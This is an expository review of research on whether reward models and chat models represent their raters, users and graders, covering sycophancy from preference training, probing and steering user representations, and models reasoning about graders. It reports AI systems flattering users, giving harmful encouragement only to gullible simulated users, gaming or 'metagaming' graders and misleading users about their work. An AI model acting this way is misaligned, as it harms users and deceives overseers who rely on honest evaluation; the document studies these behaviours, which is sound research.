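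The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same collection predicted about 72%. The reward model may work quite differently inside, but its accuracy is no reason to think it represents what raters believe, because the regression predicts almost as well from a short list of facts about the replies.

The team also optimised replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from a mixture of human and AI judgements. One method was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and the software keeps the one with the highest score. With N up to 32, this made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or wrong attribution of a poem. Reinforcement learning, the other method, increased biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before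 reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed. But reinforcement learning didn't remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

The same reward model selected less sycophantic replies when the conversation opened with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. So its scores depended partly on what the user had asked for. But that user isn't the rater, and the opening exchange didn't describe the people who had supplied the comparisons.

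The team also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies to a user who believed each one. For the sycophantic replies, they took the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's mistake, so those who chose the false reply may have done so because it convinced them, not because they enjoyed being agreed with.

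### When training amplifies agreement

A bias among raters makes the trained model more sycophantic only under some conditions, which Shapira and colleagues worked out. When a user is wrong, some of the starting model's possible replies agree with the user and others correct them. Under light training, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing replies have a higher average reward than the correcting ones. Under heavier training, a few replies with extremely high scores can matter more than the averages, and may even reverse the direction of the change.

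The average depends on how strongly raters prefer one reply to another, as well as how often. Suppose raters compare an agreeing reply with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. In log-odds, each of the nine mild preferences adds 0.41 to the total, and the strong one subtracts 4.6. The total is about −0.9, so light training makes the model agree less, even though raters usually preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

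The result also depends on how often the starting model agreed with the mistaken user. If it did so only once in 10,000 replies, multiplying the odds by 58 would still leave agreement below 1%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. In each question, the user had suggested or defended a wrong answer, and the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected it. The models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, best-of-N sampling with these models increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

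Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user who is wrong. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement, and they proved that no other correction that does this changes the trained model less. In the example with ten raters, the penalty would be 0.41, which cancels the whole gap and leaves the even split unchanged. But the correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify when the user is wrong, and training may produce forms of agreement that the detector misses.

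Shapira and colleagues didn't test the correction, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's activations and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. In an experiment on 300 poems, they used the reward to choose among as many as 32 comments on each poem. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem with the ordinary reward, and less with the corrected one.

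Some raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder, and others because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies. The public collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined loosely fit this conjecture, since the preference for agreeable answers was clearest among people who were rating as users or playing that role. A proper test would have both the message writers and strangers rate the same conversations.

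### From raters' choices to users' profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that much of the agreement raters preferred was appropriate. When the user's factual claim was valid, raters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 14.2 percentage points. A model trained on many such cases could still learn that agreement in general earns reward, and so become sycophantic even though its raters were not.

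Later preference training may add less sycophancy than people often assume. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons across the three model families, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which also allows preference training to reduce sycophancy, but it means that a biased reward model can't be the whole explanation.

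The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured involved no training at all. They placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message and tested 14 finished models. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. With a long, unrelated conversation about science and coding between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.87 points. (The users were synthetic, and the team had designed their messages to draw sycophantic replies from the models, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.)

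These assistants were using facts about a user that they first saw in the conversation, which is no evidence that they represent their raters.

### Whose judgements are in the record?

Networks can learn to recognise the people behind a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied three collections of language questions written by paid workers in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019). In one collection, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. Giving the network each question's writer as an input increased its accuracy on all three collections, from 52.2% to 56.4% in OpenBookQA.

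The network could also identify some of the most productive writers from their questions alone, particularly in a collection called CommonsenseQA. When Geva and colleagues tested it on questions by writers whose work it hadn't seen, accuracy on OpenBookQA was up to 23 points lower than with a random split of the data. Adding a few questions by a missing writer often raised accuracy substantially, so the questions weren't unusually hard. These effects were much weaker on the largest collection, which had over 400,000 examples.

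Those workers left their own phrasing in the data. A rater who compares two replies usually leaves only a choice, which makes the rater much harder to recognise. But the result shows that a network will learn individual quirks when they appear in the data and help with prediction.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the judgement but the reward model never receives it. They proved that, with enough data and every pair of replies equally represented, the usual method ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

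Under this rule, adding a third reply can change which of the first two gets the higher reward. If the ten raters also judge a reply that is accurate but rude, the six who prefer flattery might rank the replies flattering, accurate, rude, and the other four might rank them accurate, rude, flattering. The flattering reply then beats each of the others 60% of the time. The accurate reply beats the flattering one 40% of the time and the rude one every time, for an average of 70%. The accurate reply now gets the highest reward, although no rater has changed their mind. The reward model would predict that about 58% of raters prefer it to the flattering reply, when only 40% do.

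The record therefore depends on both who compared the replies and which replies the developers chose. This also gives raters a reason to lie, because the six could put flattery first again by pretending to prefer the rude reply to the polite accurate one.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from seeing this information and 20% gain ten. Showing it adds an average of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of users would vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the correct ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

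They suggest that a reward model should output a range of possible values for each reply instead of a single score. They tried this on a collection in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the network which. In one version, the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the network learned from the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data, and 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that the combined ratings depended on something besides the replies. In the example with ten raters, such a model could show that people disagree about flattery, but not who likes it.

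A reward model also contains preferences that did not come from its raters, so a preference that seems to be theirs may come partly from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every possible one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference between the Gemma and Llama models persisted.

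Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven reward models with opinion surveys. The models differed in how well they matched the public overall, but they tended to rank demographic groups in a similar order. The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. That order doesn't show who the raters were, because pretraining could have produced some of the pattern.

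### Reward models for individuals

Developers can keep more of each rater if they record who made each comparison. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method called low-rank reward modelling. It learns a few basic scoring functions that all raters share and gives each rater a short list of weights:

rater's score = w₁ × first function + w₂ × second function + …

If one function measured flattery and another accuracy, six of our ten raters would have a large weight on the first and four a large weight on the second. The weights would then show the disagreement that pooling had obscured. Because the functions are shared, a new rater's weights can be estimated from only a handful of comparisons. *PerSPL* (2026) also tries to work with few comparisons per person, by adding unrated replies and having the model predict the missing judgements.

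A reward model can fit a rater's scores without learning what the rater likes. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) started from a shared reward model and fitted two numbers for each of 1,394 people who had rated replies from 0 to 100. One number measures how generous the person is overall, and the other measures how strongly their ratings respond to the shared reward. The method pulls each person's numbers towards the average to avoid reading too much into a few ratings. This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3.

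With positive weights, however, the correction cannot change which of two replies a person is predicted to prefer, so someone who loves flattery and someone who hates it would get the same ranking. Much of the improvement came from learning who gives high marks. Knowing a person's age, gender, education or politics could not replace having their own ratings.

Reward models still have difficulty predicting individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs a reply that follows a particular user's criteria with one that violates them, and the best existing reward models picked the right one 75.94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge personalised replies had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the problem is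 that outsiders were asked what a particular user would like.

### Applying the four tests

The read-out test is whether a probe can recover a fact about the judge. A pooled reward model receives a message and a reply but no sign of which rater will judge them, so a probe has no particular rater to find. It might find general tastes. But *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a set of tools for reward models, points out that most tools for looking inside language models were built for networks that write text. Papadatos and Freedman's probe detected whether a reply was sycophantic, which is a fact about the reply rather than the judge.

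That experiment doesn't settle the use test either. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted the probe's reading from the score the reward model had already produced, so the total would have changed even if the reward model had never used the information. To settle it, they would need to alter the reward model's activations and see whether its own score changed.

To pass the disagreement test, the reward model in the misconceptions experiment would have to represent a claim as false and also represent the rater as believing it. It sometimes scored a false reply above a true one, but that doesn't show that it passed. The team defined the hardest misconceptions as those that Claude 2 itself considered most likely to be true, so the reward model may also have represented them as true.

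A pooled reward model fails the variation test for raters because it gives the same score whoever is judging. Its scores do, however, respond to the user described in the message. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that one reward model gave identical replies higher scores when the message described a white or male person. That looks more like bias than a representation of what different users want. Elle also found no evidence that prompts could steer reward models towards a chosen group's opinions.

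Personalised reward models do better on the variation test, provided they capture people's tastes and not just how generously they rate. One way to check is to compare a model trained on a person's own ratings with models trained on other people's. *TIGER* (2026) does this for researchers judging research ideas. These systems can pass the read-out and use tests fairly easily, because developers build in weights for each rater and those weights determine the score. But a weight on flattery describes a rater's tastes, not their beliefs, so it doesn't help with the disagreement test.

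By the standards set out earlier, a pooled reward model is at most a model of verdicts, and those verdicts may not match any single rater's. An assistant trained on its scores gets no signal for telling one rater from another. It could learn the raters' combined preferences, along with any quirks of the reward model. A later section describes a model that researchers trained to exploit such quirks. To represent the raters themselves, the assistant would have to draw on what it had learned elsewhere about people.

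## Do chat models represent the user they are answering?

A pooled reward model has no particular rater to represent, but a chat model receives text written by the user it is answering. Users who mention homework, a mortgage or a bad knee reveal a lot about themselves. Researchers can therefore run both tests directly, using probes for the read-out test and steering for the use test.

### Age, gender, education and income

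Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They couldn't find suitable conversations labelled with facts about the users, so they generated 13,900 by having language models play users of a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. To the end of each conversation they added the start of a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes to predict the user's attributes from the model's activations at that point. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

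To test whether the model uses its representation of the user, the researchers wrote questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, with 30 for each attribute. They steered the model towards two contrasting kinds of user and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the kind of user. With the more effective of two sets of steering directions, GPT-4 got 93% to 100% of the questions right, where guessing would get about half.

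Steering could also change what the model presented as fact. When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the team steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available.

### What the words already give away

The probe scores are weaker evidence than they look. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the text of the same conversations, without any network's activations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, and the scores of the original reading probes all fall within its margin of error. The language models playing the users had been instructed to make the attribute show, so the text alone was enough to identify it.

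Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the available room it fills:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Headroom is the gap between the floor, which is the score that simple features of the text can achieve, and the best possible score. Researchers trained some probes for whether a statement is true on one kind of statement and tested them on another. The floor was 49% and the probes reached 97%, filling 94% of the headroom. A probe for the user's age that scored 96% against a floor of 95% would fill only a fifth of the headroom, and none if the floor were one point higher. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

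This doesn't affect the steering results, which are the better evidence. However, the model may not rely on the same directions when nobody is steering it.

### Stereotypes from a few cues

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested their probes on a harder task. They trained the probes only on introductions, in which a user either stated an identity or just said hello. Then they applied them to conversations in which the user never stated an identity but asked about foods (such as miso soup), drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to some group. A probe that had learned the wording of the introductions would have had little relevant information to use in these conversations.

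In Google's Gemma 2, the probe labelled the user Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The conversations included the models' replies, which may have mentioned Asian cooking, so the probe could have been partly detecting the topic. But Llama also seemed to link the topic to the user. When the user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

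Asking the models directly would reveal almost none of this. When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

Gemma sometimes kept representing users by stereotype after they had stated a different identity. For several groups, including white and non-binary users, a probe of Gemma's internal state picked the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated one in 24% to 39%. Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct this by steering the model towards the stated identity. Steering towards "no information" worked poorly, and indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

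These probes found, at best, a representation of a type of person. Anyone who knew the individual would give the statement "I'm a man" more weight than an interest in designing clothes.

### From activations to answers

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a closer link between what a network represents and what it recommends. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues to race, gender or age and one without. Each ended with a request for five films. For every pair they computed:

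signal = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

A is the list of activations at the end of the request, in the layers that carry the cue's effect, and the double bars give the overall size of a list. Pairs with a larger signal tended to have a larger difference in films, with a correlation as high as 0.87. This correlation was strongest for cues that changed the recommendations most. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child did so in all five models, but cues suggesting a white user had no significant effect in any.

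Yan and colleagues then removed the direction associated with a cue while three of the models wrote their lists. This often suppressed the cue's effect better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally increased stereotyping. Because the researchers removed something already present instead of adding something new, the result is better evidence that the models ordinarily use the information. Their ability to remove one cue without affecting another varied widely between models and attributes.

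In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a chat model multiple-choice questions about its user after a conversation. The questions covered 13 attributes, from the user's continent to whether the user meant harm. A second copy of the model got the same questions without the conversation. The researchers then trained two simple maps, one that compressed the first copy's activations into 128 numbers and one that added those numbers to the second copy's activations, until the second copy gave similar answers. Because the second copy never saw the conversation, it could get information specific to that user only through the 128 numbers.

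Steering with this representation changed Llama 3.1's answers about the user as intended 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random direction. Steering with the representation also changed the other attributes 37% of the time, so it wasn't a clean edit by Harding's standard.

The same study gives a reason for caution about probes trained on stated identities. They scored 0.98 or more (out of 1) on new examples of the same sort, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where the model's own statements about the user counted as the right answers. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 there. The 128 numbers also differed little from user to user. Their average corresponded to a male, European, middle-income, apolitical and well-meaning person, and Holmov and colleagues estimate that only 20% of the representation was specific to the user.

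Their most striking result is that steering Llama 3.1 towards representing the user as well-meaning cut its refusals of a set of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Steering on gender had little more effect than steering in a random direction. They conclude that refusal depends partly on how the model represents the user. That may be right, but when a prompt contains only a harmful request, the request is nearly all the evidence about the user, so the direction could represent "this is a harmful request" as much as "this is a malicious user". It was also almost the same as the directions for a trusting user, a friendly user and a user who tolerates mistakes, so "intent" may be too precise a name for it.

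### What the model takes the user to want

Age and income are only indirect clues to what would please someone. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what models assume users are looking for, which bears much more directly on flattery.

The Verbalized Assumptions method begins by asking a model about the user. In the open-ended version, the model reads a message and gives three likely descriptions of the user's state of mind, with a probability for each. In the structured version, it scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine scales, including whether the user is seeking emotional support, whether they are seeking information, and whether they are right.

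The team gave the models 500 messages from each of six collections. Three of the collections contained personal questions on which models tend to be too affirming. These included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the team chose posts whose writers had. Across these three collections, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses on average. On the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini's. For ordinary chatbot use, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

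What a model says about its user may not drive its answers. Asking a model about its user can even change the behaviour under study, since models sometimes gave more sycophantic answers after stating their structured assumptions. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained 63 probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variation in the scores for the larger model and 50% for the smaller. For emotional support, they explained 91% and 77%.

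However, many of those scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini. A probe that predicts Gemini's score from Llama's activations shows that those activations contain information about whatever in the message led Gemini to that score. It doesn't quite show that Llama makes the same assumption, and a distressed message is probably easy to recognise from its words alone.

Steering gives stronger evidence. The team added each probe's direction to the activations at strengths from −4 to 4, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for three kinds of social sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, hedging, and accepting a doubtful premise. Strengthening assumptions such as "seeking validation" or "the user is right" increased emotional validation. The rank correlation between strength and score, which would be 1 if the score rose at every step, was above 0.89 for all but three probes. Steering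 towards the assumption that the user wants information or practical help reduced validation almost as steadily, with correlations below −0.79.

These correlations measure how steadily a score moves, not how far. The effect on accepting doubtful premises was small, and the effects on factual errors were weak and noisy. The name a researcher gives a direction is also only a guess about what it does, and one scale moved opposite to what was expected. Steering towards a user who wants objectivity made the answers hedge more, perhaps because a less objective model is more opinionated and therefore more direct.

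The team also tried directions trained on sycophancy itself. These reduced sycophancy by a similar amount, but at worst they cut the score a separate reward model gave the answers by more than half, compared with about a tenth for the assumption directions. Cheng and colleagues take this to suggest that the assumptions help cause the sycophancy. They say they haven't identified a unique internal state, since the directions may capture correlated features of the language or stand in for some other cause.

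The researchers suggest that models assume people want reassurance because they learned from conversations between people, who often do want it from each other. Crowdworkers were asked what support the writers of various questions wanted. For questions that implicitly sought validation, 94% of answers chose reassurance or emotional support when the listener was a person, and 58% when it was an AI. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' scores for validation-seeking averaged above 0.72, with no sign that the models allowed for this difference.

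The two groups of crowdworkers answered slightly different questions. One group imagined asking an AI themselves, while the other judged what somebody else was seeking. But in a further task, annotators read either a "message" or a "user message to an AI", and again they expected people to want more information and practical help from the AI. The gap is therefore probably real, but its origin is less certain. Models could have learned to assume that users want reassurance from raters who rewarded it or from human conversation, and a survey of users can't distinguish between the two.

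If the explanation is right, a model can represent its user, act on that representation and still fail to please them. For example, the student with the weak essay may have wanted to know what was wrong with it.

### Training on feedback from users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when different users reward different things. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and used another language model to simulate users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After each batch of conversations, they trained Llama again on that feedback.

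In one setting, the chatbot acted as a kind of therapist for simulated users who described an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them.

The team then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement would earn their approval. Text at the start of each conversation implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The trained model gave the gameable users harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with everyone else. It still did this after mentions of gullibility were removed from the descriptions, so other differences between the two groups were enough for it to distinguish them.

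The incentive to tell users apart was small. In a simplified example, 98 of 100 users give a thumbs up only to good advice, and the other two only to encouragement. Good advice for everyone gets 98 thumbs up, encouragement for everyone gets two, and giving each user what they reward gets 100. Training still produced the last strategy, although it gets only two more thumbs up than good advice for everyone.

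Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change, because the model scored no worse on them than before. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training mix.

The model evidently distinguished two types of user, but it is harder to say whether it represented anything about their minds. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and a model can respond to a trigger without representing what a gullible person believes. When they let the model reason in writing before it answered, which it hadn't done in training, it connected its advice to the user's traits. It nearly always wrote that it was acting for the user's own good, so the reasoning may be a justification for what training had already taught it to do. The users were also simulated, and real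 people don't divide as neatly into two types.

### Knowing an individual

Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of context from each of 38 real users. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this context. The largest increases came with profiles stored in memory, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added context was synthetic, which can't have been due to knowing the person. But the models' tendency to reflect the user's own viewpoint increased only when they could infer that viewpoint accurately.

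Some users are people the model has already read about. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, includes the user's email address in the text the model sees. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, used this to compare 70 well-known people in AI with 70 invented people who had the same employers but ordinary names. Any difference between these two groups should therefore come from recognising the name. The study also included 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 members of the general population.

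When the user was presented as one of the famous AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, had the largest overall effect. Claude's confidence fell by 5 points with her, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to an ordinary user.

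This is the clearest case here of behaviour that depends on a particular person and not just a type of person. It is much less clear that the model was trying to please anybody. Doubt and harsh grading might appeal to a safety researcher, but Zhong and colleagues didn't measure what the people named would have preferred. The models may simply associate certain names with texts full of doubts about AI. Their written reasoning rarely helps show which explanation is right, since Claude mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials in the main experiment.

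### Guessing the evaluator

Zhong and colleagues gave some invented users the job of testing Claude for misaligned behaviour at Anthropic. This also lowered Claude's confidence, sometimes by more than a famous name did. For some of these users, in as many as 48% of responses, Claude mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation, apparently inferring this from the user's job.

Paid raters usually leave no such clues, but Williams and colleagues point out that annotators may reveal what they like when they write the messages themselves.

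An automated judge that talks with a system over many turns might reveal its identity in the same way. Atla, a company that builds evaluation models, has designed an experiment to test this but has published no results. A system would receive the judge's correct name, a wrong name or no name, then talk with the judge, which would be a model such as Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the system received no name and still picked the right judge from N candidates more than 1/N of the time, that would show it could identify its evaluator. The other conversations can't test this properly because the system could just repeat the name it received. If systems also scored higher with the correct name than with a wrong one, that would suggest they were adapting their answers to what they knew about that judge.

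## Do models represent the graders that score them?

Unlike a user, a grader usually sends the model no messages and scores the work after the model has finished. A model that represents its grader has to infer what the grader is like from how the task looks, or draw on what it learned in training. Such inferences are easiest to look for in the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

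### What o3 wrote about being scored

In a study that OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They borrowed the word from tabletop games, where players metagame when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. Thinking about the score doesn't count as metagaming if the instructions explain all the scoring. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and its reasoning can be wrong. For example, it might correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

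The study covers part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable, before any safety training. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. The model never wrote this during tests of its abilities, so it hadn't begun to suspect that every test was an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

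In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the overall rise. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly. Training seems to have affected how often the model thought about being tested more than how well it could spot a test. One would expect this if the model had already learned the idea of a grader in pretraining, and reinforcement learning made it use that idea more.

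Strange words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, then became more frequent and more often referred to something outside the scenario. In the log scenario, the model wrote that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability", guessing both the type of judge and its criteria. It sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader that it assumed was there.

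This reasoning didn't produce a settled view of what graders want. In one scenario, the model fills in a survey privately and must then give a copy to a safety board. As training went on, its reasoning in this scenario included a growing range of guesses about what the scoring rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

The reasoning did change with incentives. In another test, the model learned that it was being evaluated and that developers wouldn't release it if it scored above a certain threshold. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold would block the release. The model was told it was being evaluated in both versions, so that alone can't explain the difference.

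Later safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of this stretch and the released model, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

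It is rare in ordinary use, at least in writing. After manual review, the researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. (The two samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable.)

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tried steering o3 along a direction that separates "evaluation" from "deployment". On some tests, steering toward either one removed misaligned actions. They concluded that this contrast wasn't the right concept, at least for this model. When o3 writes about a scoreboard, it is probably not just representing a belief that it is in a test.

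### A grader nobody had mentioned

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes similar reasoning early in the training of another model. In one case, the model had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool and keep hashtags out of the text. It listed what "the grader probably checks", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The only clues were things like a bare computer with one usable application, and unusually long or detailed instructions.

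In a stranger case, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model wondered whether the clock in "the grader's environment" was set to an earlier one. This comes close to passing the disagreement test, because the model represented the grader as working from a different date from the one it saw. This is only one transcript, and a clock setting is very different from a person's mistaken belief, but a fixed habit of doing what graders like would be unlikely to make the model think about the grader's clock.

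Anthropic found these cases worrying because the model seemed to care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. The company saw no clear examples of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also misled users about its work less often than earlier models did.

### Reading activations as text

A model can represent a grader without writing about one, so Anthropic also examined activations. Ordinary probes test for one property that the researcher chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a more open-ended method. One copy of a model turns activations into a short text description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so training favours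 descriptions that allow a good reconstruction.

For Opus 4.8, researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and took readings at 50 random points in each. A classifier based on Claude judged whether each reading was about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the readings suggested a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned one. In 0.5%, they looked "exploitative", meaning the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, and many of those may be harmless.

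These percentages are fragile. A description can contain an invented detail and still allow a good reconstruction. With 50 readings per episode, even rare mistakes add up. Suppose that one flagged reading is enough to flag an episode, and that one reading in a thousand is a false alarm, independently of the others. Then the share of episodes flagged by mistake is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

That would account for nearly the whole 5%. The readings could also miss cases, since 50 points are a small fraction of a long episode, and Anthropic thinks the true rate may be higher. Other early experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the readings weren't just hallucinations, but it doesn't trust the readings for precise rates.

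Comparing different kinds of episode is more informative, because random false alarms should be about equally common in each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one network with two sets of safeguards, reports such a comparison for coding tasks from training. Some of these tasks carry a higher risk that a model will learn to exploit an AI grader for extra reward. Signs of a grader were considerably more common in the high-risk tasks, and signs of exploiting one appeared almost exclusively there. Most of the readings contained only a reference to a grader's existence.

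Researchers checked this with simple probes. They took the difference between the model's activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions, which added that the work was part of training and would be graded. The model's activations lined up more closely with the resulting direction in the high-risk tasks and, within those tasks, in the episodes that the text readings had flagged. A third method, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, failed to measure grader awareness. Anthropic's autoencoders may have lacked the relevant features, or its method of interpreting features may have missed them.

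The readings and probes agree, so random error is an unlikely explanation, but both could share a bias. One Claude model wrote the descriptions and another judged them. For the final verdict, the judge also received a summary of the training environment, which may have made it more likely to find a grader where one plainly existed. The probes don't have that problem, but they could be responding to code that merely resembles a training exercise. Anthropic warns that a reading shows an association between the model's situation and a concept, and doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

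In the high-risk tasks, awareness increased during training by all three measures: ordinary readings, exploitative readings and a monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent guidelines. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the readings did. If the readings are even roughly right, most of a model's representation of its grader never appears in what it writes. All of this work used a version of the model that differed in important ways from the one Anthropic released.

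### Suppressing the grader in Fable 5

To test whether the model used this representation, researchers steered it away from three directions associated with being graded. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward it earned on these tasks also fell, and fell most when researchers steered it away from the direction that most specifically described exploiting an AI judge.

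The steering barely reduced the quality of the output, so general damage is unlikely to explain the result. It mostly changed how the model presented its work rather than the content of its solutions. The researchers also saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

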